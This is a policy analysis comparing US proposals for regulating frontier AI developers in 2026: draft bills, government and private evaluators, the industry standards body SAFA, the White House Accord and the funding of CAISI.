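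Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department. An evaluator that found an imminent risk of this kind would have to tell the department within 72 hours of completing its assessment. Commerce could then ask a federal judge in Washington, D.C., to suspend the model. The bill would bar every other department, agency and official from doing so.

Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes the bill as an early, private draft. The firm takes the thresholds of $500 million in revenue and $1 billion in research spending from the June framework, so the draft may use different ones.

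The requirement that a risk be imminent is a serious weakness. A model that could help someone build a biological weapon might be dangerous for months before anyone tried to build one, and by the time an attack was imminent, a court order might come too late. The 72-hour deadline is also less strict than it sounds, because it starts when the evaluator finishes its assessment. ARI would require examiners to report an imminent risk immediately.

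Anthropic has an obvious interest in these limits after the government forced it to withdraw two models in June. The requirement to go before a judge would probably prevent a repeat, but the exact wording would matter, because the June directive formally restricted foreign nationals' access and did not order a suspension. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, wrote on X that the draft was "pretty reasonable" and went further than other frontier developers had. He still considered it weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a House bill that would let the Commerce Secretary order an emergency halt.

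The draft would also override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. Reuters' *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws without setting federal* (2026) reported that Anthropic had asked Congress in June not to do this without a "rigorous" federal law. Anthropic's framework sets a demanding standard for such a law, and a bill that can stop a model only when disaster is imminent may not meet it.

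### OpenAI: a mandatory test without a veto

OpenAI proposes building on CAISI. Congress would give the office a permanent legal basis, enough money, and the freedom to hire quickly and offer competitive pay. CAISI would also get access to classified computing facilities, and its director would report to the Commerce Secretary or another senior cabinet official.

Once CAISI had the staff and equipment, developers would have to submit the most capable models to it for evaluation before public release. CAISI would assess the models' capabilities and safeguards and recommend ways to reduce the risks, but could not approve or block a release. The developer would decide whether to release the model, and would have to publish the findings and explain how it had responded.

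OpenAI's argument that elected governments should determine the safeguards is hard to reconcile with letting a company release a model that a government office has found dangerous. Publicity would restrain some developers, and OpenAI also wants companies to remain liable for severe harm. But Thomas's objection to relying on lawsuits applies too, because no developer could pay for the damage from a catastrophe.

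If CAISI missed the legal deadline for its evaluation for any reason, including a lack of staff or computing power, the developer could release the model without penalty. OpenAI's worry is reasonable, since an understaffed office could otherwise hold up every new model. However, the rule would also let an administration or Congress prevent evaluations by underfunding CAISI. Models with unfamiliar capabilities may also take the longest to evaluate, which would make them the most likely to be released untested.

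OpenAI proposes more ambitious oversight of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the development of their successors. It wants CAISI to urgently develop ways to measure this, and private assessors certified by CAISI to periodically check developers' progress and safeguards. These assessments would cover highly capable models in internal use, which a test before public release would miss.

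### ARI: minimum standards and an emergency brake

ARI would give the government the most power. Each developer would write a safety framework covering five areas. Four are largely the same as Anthropic's, although the first also includes chemical, nuclear and explosive threats. The fifth is harmful manipulation, such as influence operations run by foreign states. The regulator would set the minimum that every framework must meet.

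Government examiners would then check whether the developer follows its framework, which ARI calls compliance, and whether the framework meets the federal minimum, which it calls adequacy. Google's first-stage audit would be mostly limited to compliance. ARI would never let a private body decide on adequacy, because that judgment shapes the next set of rules. A permanent team would oversee each company, as Federal Reserve supervisors do at the largest banks.

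In an emergency, certain senior officials could order a developer to stop training, using or releasing a model. The order would take effect at once and lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. If the government did, the order would stay in force during a fast-track hearing, up to a fixed limit. The court could uphold it only with substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. Thomas's SRO plan has no equivalent.

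The whole system would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it. Before then, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, would review each part. Nine years is a long time in AI, but a shorter term might discourage the best candidates from joining the agency and encourage developers to wait for the system to expire. Hoefer's proposed five-year limit for a compulsory SRO would make both problems worse.

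### How far the plans rely on private assessors

These plans share a good deal with the private approach, mainly because the government has too few people to examine every AI model. OpenAI says it wants several sources of expertise and no "single institutional gatekeeper". Anthropic wants to use public money or a common industry fund to help new evaluators get started, and thinks a government agency could eventually replace those evaluators.

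ARI would begin with government examiners alone. It expects the government to keep up with the technology but not with the number of examinations, so private assessors would join in two steps if enough qualified independent verification organizations (IVOs) emerged. At first, the government and an IVO chosen by the developer would both examine the developer in each area of risk. Later, two IVOs, one chosen by the developer and one by the government, could do most of this work, but federal examiners would always do some of it.

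Evaluators have a conflict of interest when the developers they assess pay them. Anthropic's draft bill would allow such payments as long as the fee did not depend on the result. That would stop developers from paying more for a favorable result, but an evaluator may still go easy on a client to keep its business. Anthropic's framework acknowledges the risk of "evaluator shopping" and suggests that the government rate evaluators and assign them at random in high-stakes cases. ARI would send all fees through a fund run by the regulator, limit how much of its revenue an IVO could get from one developer, and rotate assessors regularly.

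ARI insists that its IVOs would not form a "self-regulating guild", because they could not make rules or impose penalties. Yet ARI models their supervision on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, a private non-profit under the SEC that inspects the auditors of listed companies. The difference between a government regulator and a supervised SRO is therefore smaller than the labels suggest. The main remaining disputes are over who writes the rules and who can act when a developer breaks them.

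### Speed and political control

Amodei concedes that Congress can take years to pass a law. He also concludes from Anthropic's voluntary safety policy that unimportant items on a fixed list of requirements could easily take up 95% of a company's effort while some of the biggest risks are missing from the list. Changing a law is much harder than revising a company's own policy, as supporters of an SRO also argue.

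The three plans therefore leave much of the detail out of the statute. Under Anthropic's framework, the agency would review at least once a year which developers the law covers. OpenAI would add to CAISI's duties gradually. ARI worries that automated research could make models advance faster than standards could follow, so it would have developers report on that automation every quarter and within four business days of a major change.

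A regulator would learn from such reports that its rules were out of date, but it would still have to update them. Congress could give an agency something like FINRA's shortcut for minor rule changes, but none of the three plans describes one.

The other difficulty is political control of the agency. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) described the June directive as a de facto licensing regime and concluded that Congress urgently needed to pass a framework. The best reply to people who fear such control may therefore be that the government can already stop a model, and a statute requiring evidence, equal treatment and a hearing in court would limit the government's power as well as add to it. Amodei wants protection against political favoritism for this reason, and argues that neither governments nor companies can safely have full control of AI.

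Courts are much better at stopping an unjustified order than at making a reluctant agency act. Under Anthropic's draft, a dangerous model would stay in use if the Commerce Department chose not to go to a judge. OpenAI's plan would put CAISI's director closer to the cabinet, which could bring more money and influence but also more political pressure. Thomas's SRO has an advantage in dealing with inaction, because the supervisor could act if the SRO failed to, and the SRO could impose at least lighter sanctions if the supervisor was unwilling. The government plans rely more on published evaluations and whistleblowers to shame a passive agency into action.

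### The bills in December 2026

Congress has not passed a frontier AI law. The FRONTIER Act, introduced on July 23 (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026), is still under revision. Its Democratic co-author, Lori Trahan, may go ahead without her Republican partner, Jay Obernolte, according to a Politico report cited in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026). Obernolte hopes to pass a House bill from the summer before the new Congress meets on January 3, according to the Russian newspaper Vedomosti (*Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ*, 2026). The bill would establish CAISI in law and give it $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, ten times its current budget.

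Several other proposals are at an earlier stage:

- **The SAFE AI Act** has sponsors from both parties but no published text. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) promises civil penalties, emergency authority to stop dangerous models, and freedom for states to go further.
- **A Senate draft** on catastrophic risk comes from the Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*
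- **The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act**, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would pause advanced AI development until a federal agency existed to protect the public, as Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) explains.
- **The National AI Charter Act**, a framework from Representative Pramila Jayapal, would make AI companies obtain a federal charter, as national banks do. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) reports that charter fees would fund a new authority and that high-risk systems would need federal approval before release.

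The November elections improved the prospects for regulation. Democrats will hold at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats from January. In a September poll, 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). The poll does not show whether respondents would prefer an agency to an SRO. Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, has said that tech billionaires cannot reliably police themselves. Her committee oversees the SEC, so her view could matter for any plan for the SEC to supervise an industry body.

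Lawmakers remain divided over state AI laws. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that 203 state legislators signed a letter in June opposing a three-year freeze on such laws in another House draft. Trahan's revision of the FRONTIER Act would let more protective state laws stand. That may win over some Democrats, but it removes part of what the industry wants in return for federal rules. The White House has shown little interest in compromise. In February it told Utah's Senate that a Republican's bill requiring large developers to publish safety plans was "unfixable", and the bill died there.

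A bill normally needs 60 votes to overcome a Senate filibuster, so Democrats would need four Republican votes even if all Democrats voted together. Overriding a presidential veto would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House, which is at least 11 more senators and about 31 more representatives than the Democrats will have. A law creating a compulsory SRO would need the same number of votes, but Trump might be more willing to sign one, since he favors self-policing.

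Rob Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, doubts that a strong standalone bill could survive a veto at today's level of concern. He suggests starting with measures that might win very large majorities, such as whistleblower protections, compulsory incident reports and a working "kill switch". None of these would require developers to get a regulator's approval before releasing a model.

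## The case for private oversight with a smaller federal role

Two other approaches would leave more of the work to private organizations. Government could license several competing assessors to check developers' safety measures, or let developers agree on standards and hire their own auditors. Only licensing needs a law, and the largest developers had begun to organize themselves by the autumn of 2026.

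### Certification in exchange for protection from lawsuits

Dean Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes letting developers opt in to oversight by a private body that the government has authorized. The body would check that a developer took more care than the law otherwise requires. In return, the developer would be protected from tort liability when customers misused its models. For example, if a criminal used a certified developer's model to break into a hospital's network, the hospital could not sue the developer for damages.

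Ball chose this reward because he mainly wants to prevent physical injury and property loss from fraud or cyberattacks, which are the usual subjects of tort suits. Legislators could add other harms, such as algorithmic discrimination, but he thinks they would then have to offer protection from civil rights suits too.

He opposes a single government regulator on practical and political grounds, and doubts that traditional regulation could adapt quickly enough. He takes no position on which method of oversight works best. He therefore argues that the government should authorize several private bodies and let them compete on cost, technical standards and ways of checking compliance. The scheme would also compete with existing law, because developers that saw no benefit in joining could stay out.

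The idea of competing private regulators is older than Ball's proposal. As Daniel King recounts, Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar at the University of Toronto, and Jack Clark of Anthropic proposed "regulatory markets" for AI in April 2023. King is a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank where Ball was also a fellow. In a regulatory market, the government sets the goals, and licensed private regulators compete to find the best way of reaching them. Hadfield and Clark would require companies to buy the services of one of these regulators, whereas Ball would let each developer decide whether to use one.

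Ball would also have the private bodies oversee whole companies rather than individual models. He points out that many legal thresholds failed to cover the first reasoning models, which were clearly at the frontier but gained much of their ability from extra training after the main run. Developers also adjust their models almost weekly, so it can be hard to say when one model ends and another begins. A body that oversaw the whole company could examine its internal models, research practices and security as well as its products.

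The bargain is attractive only if developers expect to lose lawsuits over their customers' misuse. A careless developer would also have to change the most to qualify. Thomas's point about catastrophes applies here too, since a developer that could never pay for the damage gains little from immunity. Immunity would matter more for smaller, more frequent harms such as fraud. If a private body certified developers too easily, victims would lose their right to sue without becoming any safer. Ball's proposal includes safeguards against such a "race to the bottom".

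California considered a similar plan in S.B. 813, which state senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025. The state's attorney general would have designated private bodies to certify AI models, and certified developers would have had some protection in lawsuits over injuries and property damage. The bill did not pass that year.

### Licensed verifiers in the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act, the House bill from Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, makes outside assessment compulsory for the biggest developers, so it does not depend on a reward to attract them. As introduced in July, it divides developers into three tiers, which King sets out:

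| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any developer of a model trained with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new frontier model and tell the Commerce Department about critical safety incidents |
| Large frontier developer | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in development spending over the past three years | Also publish and follow a safety framework, and hire an outside auditor to certify that it does |
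| Very large frontier developer | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in development spending over the past three years | Also have a licensed IVO judge whether its safety measures are adequate |

An auditor of a large developer needs basic competence but no license. Judging whether a framework is any good is harder than checking that a company follows it, so the bill reserves that task for IVOs. The process has five steps:

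1. The Commerce Department sets the licensing criteria, which include minimum technical qualifications and independence from the client. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security oversees the system.
2. Organizations that meet the criteria receive licenses, and each very large developer chooses an IVO from among them.
3. The developer gives its IVO access to all its operations and records.
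4. The IVO judges whether the developer's framework, governance and safeguards reduce catastrophic risk to an acceptable level.
5. Every six months, the IVO sends its findings to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time.

Because the developer and the government receive the findings together, the developer cannot hide a bad result or press for changes before the government sees it. The Commerce Secretary can suspend the development or use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, but King describes no penalty for a developer whose safeguards are inadequate well before that point. If there is no penalty, an IVO could report twice a year that a developer's safeguards were too weak while the developer kept releasing models. The IVO itself can lose its license for biased or shoddy work.

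King's main argument for the bill is that it keeps technical standards out of the statute. If the greatest danger shifted from the models to how customers adapted them, IVOs could change what they examined without waiting for Congress. He also expects the new market to attract insurance specialists, engineers from the AI companies and experts from government AI safety institutes.

King finds two faults in the definitions. A developer is "very large" only if it meets both financial tests, so a company that spent well over $10 billion on research before selling anything would escape the IVO assessment. The Under Secretary can raise the computing threshold but not lower it, even though better methods may let developers build equally dangerous models with less computing power. He would count a developer as very large if it met either test, and let the Under Secretary lower the threshold as well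 as raise it. He would also cover any model that scored high enough on benchmarks for dangerous capabilities.

The FRONTIER Act has won over some critics of the discussion draft that preceded it. Charlie Bullock called the draft "net-negative as written" but called the Act "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced".

### Several verifiers or one SRO

An IVO under the FRONTIER Act gives an expert opinion on one client, and the government decides whether to act on that opinion. Unlike an SRO, an IVO cannot write rules for the industry or punish anyone. It must also be independent of the company it assesses, whereas the companies are members of an SRO and usually have seats on its board.

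Having several verifiers makes the system less fragile. If one IVO grew too close to its clients, Commerce could withdraw its license and the others would continue working. A captured SRO would be harder to close because no other body would be doing its work. Different IVOs could also try different methods, and over time the government could see which ones found real problems.

But developers would choose their own IVOs, which could lead to the "evaluator shopping" that Anthropic warns of in its framework. King argues that no developer wants an assessor that charges more than its rivals or is known to be slow or incompetent, but a developer may still want a lenient one. The threat of losing its license would deter an IVO from leniency only if Commerce had experts who could recognize a poor assessment. Thomas's supervisor would need the same expertise.

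The small number of clients makes the problem worse. Few companies spend $10 billion on AI development in three years, so an IVO might depend on one or two of them for most of its income. ARI's plan to collect fees through the regulator and rotate assessors would help, but it would also weaken the competition King is counting on.

Different methods would also make results harder to compare, and two IVOs might disagree about the same safeguards. King wants Congress to invest heavily in CAISI so that it can supply shared measurement methods, while other officials handle licensing and enforcement. Without some agreement on measurement, "acceptable" risk could mean something different at each company.

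### How a federal plan became a private one

The AI companies first tried to organize with the government's help, but the draft executive order for a joint public-private body stalled. Stan reports that the order did not win enough support inside the administration. 李 blames Mark Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang, which is compatible with Stan's account because both men had access to Trump.

Besides objecting to the government's role, Zuckerberg rejected industry-wide coordination on safety standards and wanted each company to take responsibility for its own products, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). Huang attacked the reasons for having such a body. At a conference on September 14, he called predictions that AI could destroy humanity irresponsible and "not grounded on science". Trump, who has dismissed warnings about AI as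 "hoaxes", telephoned him while he was on stage. Huang's company sells the chips that developers use to train their models, so it would lose business if safety rules slowed those developers down.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were discussing a standards body before Amodei publicly called on September 12 for coordination on testing and auditing, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. Three days later, OpenAI confirmed the work and said the idea came from Hassabis's proposal, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). That proposal included a federal overseer and would eventually have become mandatory, but the companies' version, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), has neither feature.

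### What SAFA would do

李 lists four planned functions:

- It would support outside testing of models before their release.
- It would set standards for how developers report safety and security incidents.
- It would work out what the safety commitments that developers have already made require in practice.
- It would set up a system for qualifying independent auditors.

The working group has not agreed on whether SAFA should also test models itself. CAISI already does some testing, but some members doubt it has the resources to keep up as models become more complex, and they want SAFA to add its own tests. The division of work between the two is unsettled. SAFA could stay small if it only set standards for outside testers, and it would have fewer reasons to be lenient with the companies that fund it. Running tests would give it direct knowledge of the models, but its founders would then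 be paying for evaluations of their own products.

The companies have not defined which models SAFA would cover either. SAFA would write the benchmarks used to decide which models need evaluation. 李 reports that Meta and many developers of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, would probably be left out of the first round, though SAFA's standards might apply to them later if their models became capable enough. Some people in the industry already fear that the standards will shut competitors out, and Aidan Gomez, the head of the Canadian AI company Cohere, has accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel".

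SAFA's founders appear to want credibility with both political parties. The people under consideration to lead it include Sriram Krishnan, a former AI adviser to Trump, and Arati Prabhakar, who directed the White House science office under Biden. Possible science advisers include Beth Barnes, who founded the model-testing organization METR, and Paul Christiano, an adviser to CAISI who also sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation. Some of the people under consideration had not been formally approached by late September.

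In 2023, these companies and Microsoft founded an earlier joint organization, the Frontier Model Forum. Their joint announcement, Google's *Frontier Model Forum*, promised work on technical evaluations and a public library of solutions. The Forum describes its tasks as identifying best practices, supporting research, and helping companies and governments share information. It does not police its members. 李 describes SAFA as an attempt to create a body with more power to enforce its standards, possibly with a direct role in testing. One person who had worked with the Forum was skeptical, and told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to worries about risk by creating another organization.

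SAFA still seems to be a plan in early December 2026. The companies hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. On September 28, Stan wrote that its enforcement powers had not been set out. Even launching on schedule would do little to show whether SAFA could discipline a founding company that broke its standards.

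### The White House Accord

On September 29, while SAFA was still taking shape, Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page White House Accord. It commits the companies to four layers of control, which the National Law Review describes:

1. **Internal controls** monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, both during training and in use. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and the chance that a model will hack into other systems.
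2. **An internal team** checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. **An independent outside auditor or evaluator** checks the controls again.
4. **An independent committee of the board** receives the findings of both and makes sure that managers act on them.

Banks and listed companies use much the same arrangement so that managers are not the only judges of their own controls. Zuckerberg and Huang could sign the Accord because it leaves each company in charge of its own safety, which is close to what Zuckerberg had wanted, and gives no authority to SAFA or a government agency.

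The Accord has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding". It sets no penalties, and no agency is responsible for checking compliance. The signatories did not define an independent auditor, agree on what auditors should test, or promise to publish the results. A company can therefore choose and pay its own auditor, keep the report private, and let its own directors decide what to do about a serious problem. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, interprets the Accord as a decision to stay with self-regulation.

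The signatories have since agreed to some dates. After they met with the administration's AI task force on December 3, the White House said each company would form its internal team and hire an outside auditor by December 31, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, and the companies "will aim" to have their board committees review compliance by the same day. Most companies will therefore have to choose their auditors before SAFA can set the qualifications for them.

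### Could the Federal Trade Commission enforce a promise?

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that the Accord may have more force than it appears to. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive consumers, and a company that publicly promised outside audits and then skipped them might be doing that. If so, the FTC could punish it without any new AI law.

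FTC enforcement would work best for simple promises, such as hiring an auditor by a certain date. Proving that a company's controls were not "robust" would be much harder, and Cato itself asks which agency or document would settle the question. SAFA could help by turning broad commitments into specific ones, but the threat of an FTC case also gives companies a reason to keep their promises vague. A company could also announce that it was leaving the Accord. The FTC might penalize it for breaking its promise before then, but would have a weak case against its conduct after an honest withdrawal.

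Cato's larger concern is the government's own conduct. The Accord does not specify what sanctions a company might face or whether a good audit would protect it from them. The administration could sue, or it could again use export controls, as it did against Anthropic in June. A company that signed hoping for predictable treatment has no assurance of getting it. A law like the FRONTIER Act would at least state when the government could step in, though the Act's emergency power would still leave much to the Commerce Secretary's judgment.

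### The task force's report

Jay Clayton leads the task force, which Trump named the Super Intelligence Force. Clayton formerly chaired the SEC, which supervises FINRA. The task force's report has a 120-day deadline, which falls around the start of February 2027.

The timing will make it hard to judge the Accord. The first board reviews are due on January 31, and auditors hired in late December will have had about a month to learn how a company works. Clayton's team may be able to report that the companies have set up their controls, but it will have little evidence of whether the controls catch anything.

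In December the Force was focused on carrying out the Accord. The White House statement also addressed recent discoveries by AI companies that had raised fears about encryption, and repeated the government's view that these "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". The statement gives little indication of whether the report will recommend a law. The signatories left that possibility open in the Accord: "Over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations."

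### Speed, and the freedom to leave

Supporters of voluntary oversight can point to how quickly it started. The draft executive order stalled and Congress passed nothing, but the Accord's first deadlines fall about three months after the signing. FINRA took 18 months to relax one day-trading rule. The comparison somewhat favors the Accord, because hiring an auditor takes less work than agreeing on a rule that every company must follow.

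Cato's main argument is flexibility. Companies can change their controls as their models change, and they can choose an auditor without waiting for the government to license one. Audits may also find a weakness before it causes harm. If something goes wrong anyway, a court can use the records to tell recklessness from an honest accident. The National Law Review adds that a duty to have effective, independently tested controls may stay useful longer than detailed rules about how to build a model.

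These are good reasons to begin with voluntary audits while Congress debates a law, but weaker reasons to rely on them alone, because a company can leave when the commitments become burdensome. A brokerage that leaves FINRA generally has to stop dealing with the public, while a developer that left SAFA or the Accord could keep selling its models. Anthropic has already dropped one of its own safety guarantees because its competitors were moving ahead. Procurement rules or insurers could discourage companies from leaving, but neither SAFA nor the Accord has such backing yet.

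Voluntary commitments also don't cover companies that never joined. Cato raises the case of a new frontier developer that ignores the Accord. Courts might eventually treat the Accord's practices as the normal standard of care and hold the developer to it, but someone would have to suffer harm and sue first.

The companies are now discussing commitments far more demanding than an audit. On November 22, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that developers agree on limits for their models and not cross them until researchers could better understand and monitor AI behavior (do Rosario, *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development*, 2026). The limits would be based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Altman endorsed the idea, but Pachocki did not say where the first limit should be or when it should apply. A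 developer that reached the limit first would have to wait, and a rival outside the agreement could overtake it.

Companies sometimes slow development for safety on their own. In an essay on November 30, Amodei said that Anthropic would delay the main training of a new model by at least six weeks to improve its safeguards, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*. He called the delay "very substantial" in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. He also asked Congress to let the government halt dangerous development and to make every developer wait 60 to 90 days before using its latest models to train their successors. He evidently does not expect voluntary restraint to be enough, even though his company is helping to set up SAFA.

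## Whether industry fees solve the appropriations problem

A voluntary body such as SAFA can spend only what its founders choose to give it, and most government regulators can spend only what Congress provides each year. Supporters of a supervised SRO want compulsory industry fees instead. Their argument has four premises:

1. A regulator of frontier AI needs a large and steady income.
2. Annual appropriations are small, late and political.
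3. Fees from the industry avoid these problems.
4. Congress grants fee funding and market salaries to SROs, and not to government agencies.

If all four claims are true, an SRO is the better choice. CAISI's history supports the first two. The fourth is much weaker, because several federal agencies already rely on fees for their funding.

### CAISI's budget

Congress pays for CAISI through the yearly act that funds the Commerce Department, the Justice Department and several science agencies. Federal fiscal year 2027 began on October 1, 2026.

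| | Amount for CAISI |
|---|---|
| Appropriated in each of fiscal 2024, 2025 and 2026 | $10 million |
| Available in fiscal 2026, including a loan | About $15 million |
| President's request for fiscal 2027 | $27 million |
| Limit in the bill that the House science committee approved in June | $20 million a year |
| Obernolte's estimate of what CAISI needs | Close to $100 million a year |

FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that CAISI's funding has stayed flat at $10 million. Inflation has eroded that sum while the models have become far more capable. Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations Tech Funding in Commerce, Justice and Science Bill* reports that Congress told NIST to spend at least $55 million on AI for 2026, of which "up to" $10 million was for CAISI, making that amount a maximum.

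Nearly everyone involved agrees that CAISI needs more resources. Michael Kratsios, Trump's chief science and technology official, told a House hearing in July that it could "certainly benefit from more resources". Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, said she would have supported $100 million a year. Brian Babin, the committee's Republican chairman, went further, suggesting in *Opening Statement of Chairman Brian Babin at Full Committee Markup* that the right figure might be higher than any in the proposed amendments. So far this agreement has not produced a larger appropriation.

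Transformer reports that CAISI is filling part of the gap with a loan of $10 million over two years from the Technology Modernization Fund, which finances upgrades to federal agencies' technology. CAISI may have to repay the loan out of later appropriations, because the fund's managers began to favor full repayment in May 2025, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Appropriators Back $5M in TMF Funding, Match House Proposal* (2026). The fund's own income is also unsteady. Congress gave it $1 billion in 2021, took back $100 million in 2024 and provided only $5 million for 2026.

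The administration's request for 2027 would more than double CAISI's budget, adding $16 million to a base that NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* puts at $11 million. The increase would pay for 34 new positions and raise the number of rapid evaluations that CAISI publishes in 2027 from four to eight. About $5 million of it would go to research and published evaluations "promoting frontier AI that protects free speech and American values". An administration can therefore use the budget to influence what a testing office looks for. In June the same administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments, which casts doubt on the promised evaluations.

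CAISI also competes for money with the rest of NIST. The request would cut NIST's total budget from $1.85 billion to $854 million, although about two-thirds of the reduction comes from dropping one-time projects lawmakers had added. Congress may well refuse the cut. For 2026 the administration asked for a cut of $325 million, and a House panel instead voted for an increase of nearly $123 million, MeriTalk reported. For 2027, however, the House bill would give NIST's research account, which pays for CAISI, $725 million excluding lawmakers' local projects, according to the House Appropriations Committee Democrats' *FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Summary*. That is about $119 million less than in 2026, so a larger CAISI would probably mean cuts to other research.

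The money also comes late. Much of the government shut down for 43 days in the autumn of 2025, and Trump did not sign the act that funds NIST for fiscal 2026 until January 23, almost four months into the fiscal year. Congress had passed no regular bills for fiscal 2027 by October 1, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate MilCon Bill Funds Full $28.6B Construction Request* (2026). The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released five of its bills only on November 12. A stopgap law runs until December 11 and largely keeps funding at 2026 levels. Agencies generally cannot start new programs under a stopgap, so CAISI must wait for the increase even if Congress eventually approves it.

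Britain's AI Security Institute, CAISI's counterpart, also depends on public money, but Transformer reports that it has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff. CAISI's shortfall therefore doesn't prove that public funding must be inadequate, since Congress could choose to fund it better.

### A promise of money is not money

Congress normally funds an office in two steps. An authorization sets up the office or program and states how much Congress may later provide. An appropriation then lets the office spend money from the Treasury. Congress can authorize $100 million but appropriate only $10 million, or nothing.

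One of the bills that would establish CAISI in law, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would authorize $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. The House science committee approved it in June. Its sponsor, Obernolte, called the $20 million "insufficient", Roll Call reported. Even if the bill passed, CAISI would receive only the money that Congress appropriated. Its legal basis would also lapse after five years, according to the bill-tracking site PolicyRisk.

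The committee could not easily raise the figure. According to Transformer's sources, a House rule keeps new bills from authorizing more than a ceiling that the House Appropriations Committee sets, which is $20 million for CAISI. Transformer reports that lawmakers' attempts to go higher ended before anyone formally introduced an amendment, but the House Science Committee lists Obernolte's amendment for $100 million as offered and then withdrawn. Obernolte said publicly that nobody yet knew the right amount. Babin did not mention a ceiling, but he warned against setting the figure in a way that would "undermine future progress on the bill", which fits Transformer's account of the ceiling. If that account is right, the members who control appropriations can also limit how much other committees authorize.

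The committee put off two related questions. Lofgren withdrew an amendment on repaying loans, and Obernolte withdrew one that would have removed a cap on how many "critical technical experts" CAISI could hire.

Obernolte and Trahan's broader discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, was more generous. It would have given CAISI $300 million over three years and let it pay such experts more than the usual government limits, according to Cybersecurity Dive. The pay provision shows that some members of Congress are willing to offer an agency what Thomas says only SROs receive. The $300 million would still have depended on later appropriations.

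### Why the companies cannot simply pay CAISI

The leading developers could easily afford to cover CAISI's $10 million, but federal law restricts outside funding of agencies and their staff. The Miscellaneous Receipts Act requires officials who receive money for the government to deposit it in the Treasury, and their agency cannot spend it without permission from Congress. A related principle bars an agency from adding outside money to its appropriation, because that could let it exceed the spending limit Congress set. A criminal statute also generally forbids private parties to supplement a federal employee's salary for official work, so a developer could not make up the difference between government and industry pay.

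Congress often makes exceptions to the Miscellaneous Receipts Act. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Making appropriations for the Departments of Commerce and Justice* (2026), a draft bill for fiscal 2027, would let the International Trade Administration keep and use $12 million in fees "notwithstanding section 3302 of title 31", the section that contains the Act.

NIST has its own exceptions. It charges customers for calibrating instruments and for reference materials, the samples that laboratories use to check their measurements. Like other federal laboratories, it can accept money, staff and equipment from a partner under a cooperative research agreement. The Commerce Department can also accept gifts that support its work. A developer might therefore be able to help pay for a joint research project with CAISI.

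These exceptions would not fund a regulator. Each payment is voluntary, and most are for a particular service or project. A large gift from a company whose model CAISI was testing would also create a conflict of interest. CAISI could not bill every frontier developer for its general running costs unless Congress passed a law allowing it.

### How FINRA raises its money

FINRA charges its member firms a yearly assessment based on their gross income, another based on how many registered staff they employ, and a small fee on sales of securities. It also charges for registering brokers, giving qualification exams and reviewing the documents for some securities offerings. These fees support a budget of more than $1 billion a year.

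FINRA's board sets that budget without a vote in Congress. It files fee changes with the SEC and can have them take effect immediately. During the autumn 2025 government shutdown, the SEC sent most of its staff home while FINRA kept operating. The third premise therefore holds for the regulator itself, since fees let it avoid the yearly struggle over appropriations.

FINRA's fee income can fall in a bad market, when trading and brokerage revenue decline, so it keeps large financial reserves. A new AI regulator would start with no reserves, and its members' finances may change much faster than those of an established industry.

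The number of members is a bigger difference. FINRA has more than 3,200 member firms, according to Hoefer in the Washington Examiner, so the average firm pays a little over $300,000 for each $1 billion FINRA collects, and most pay less. If five frontier developers split a $100 million budget equally, each would pay $20 million. They could afford that, but each would know that its departure would cut the regulator's income by a fifth.

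### A levy on computing power

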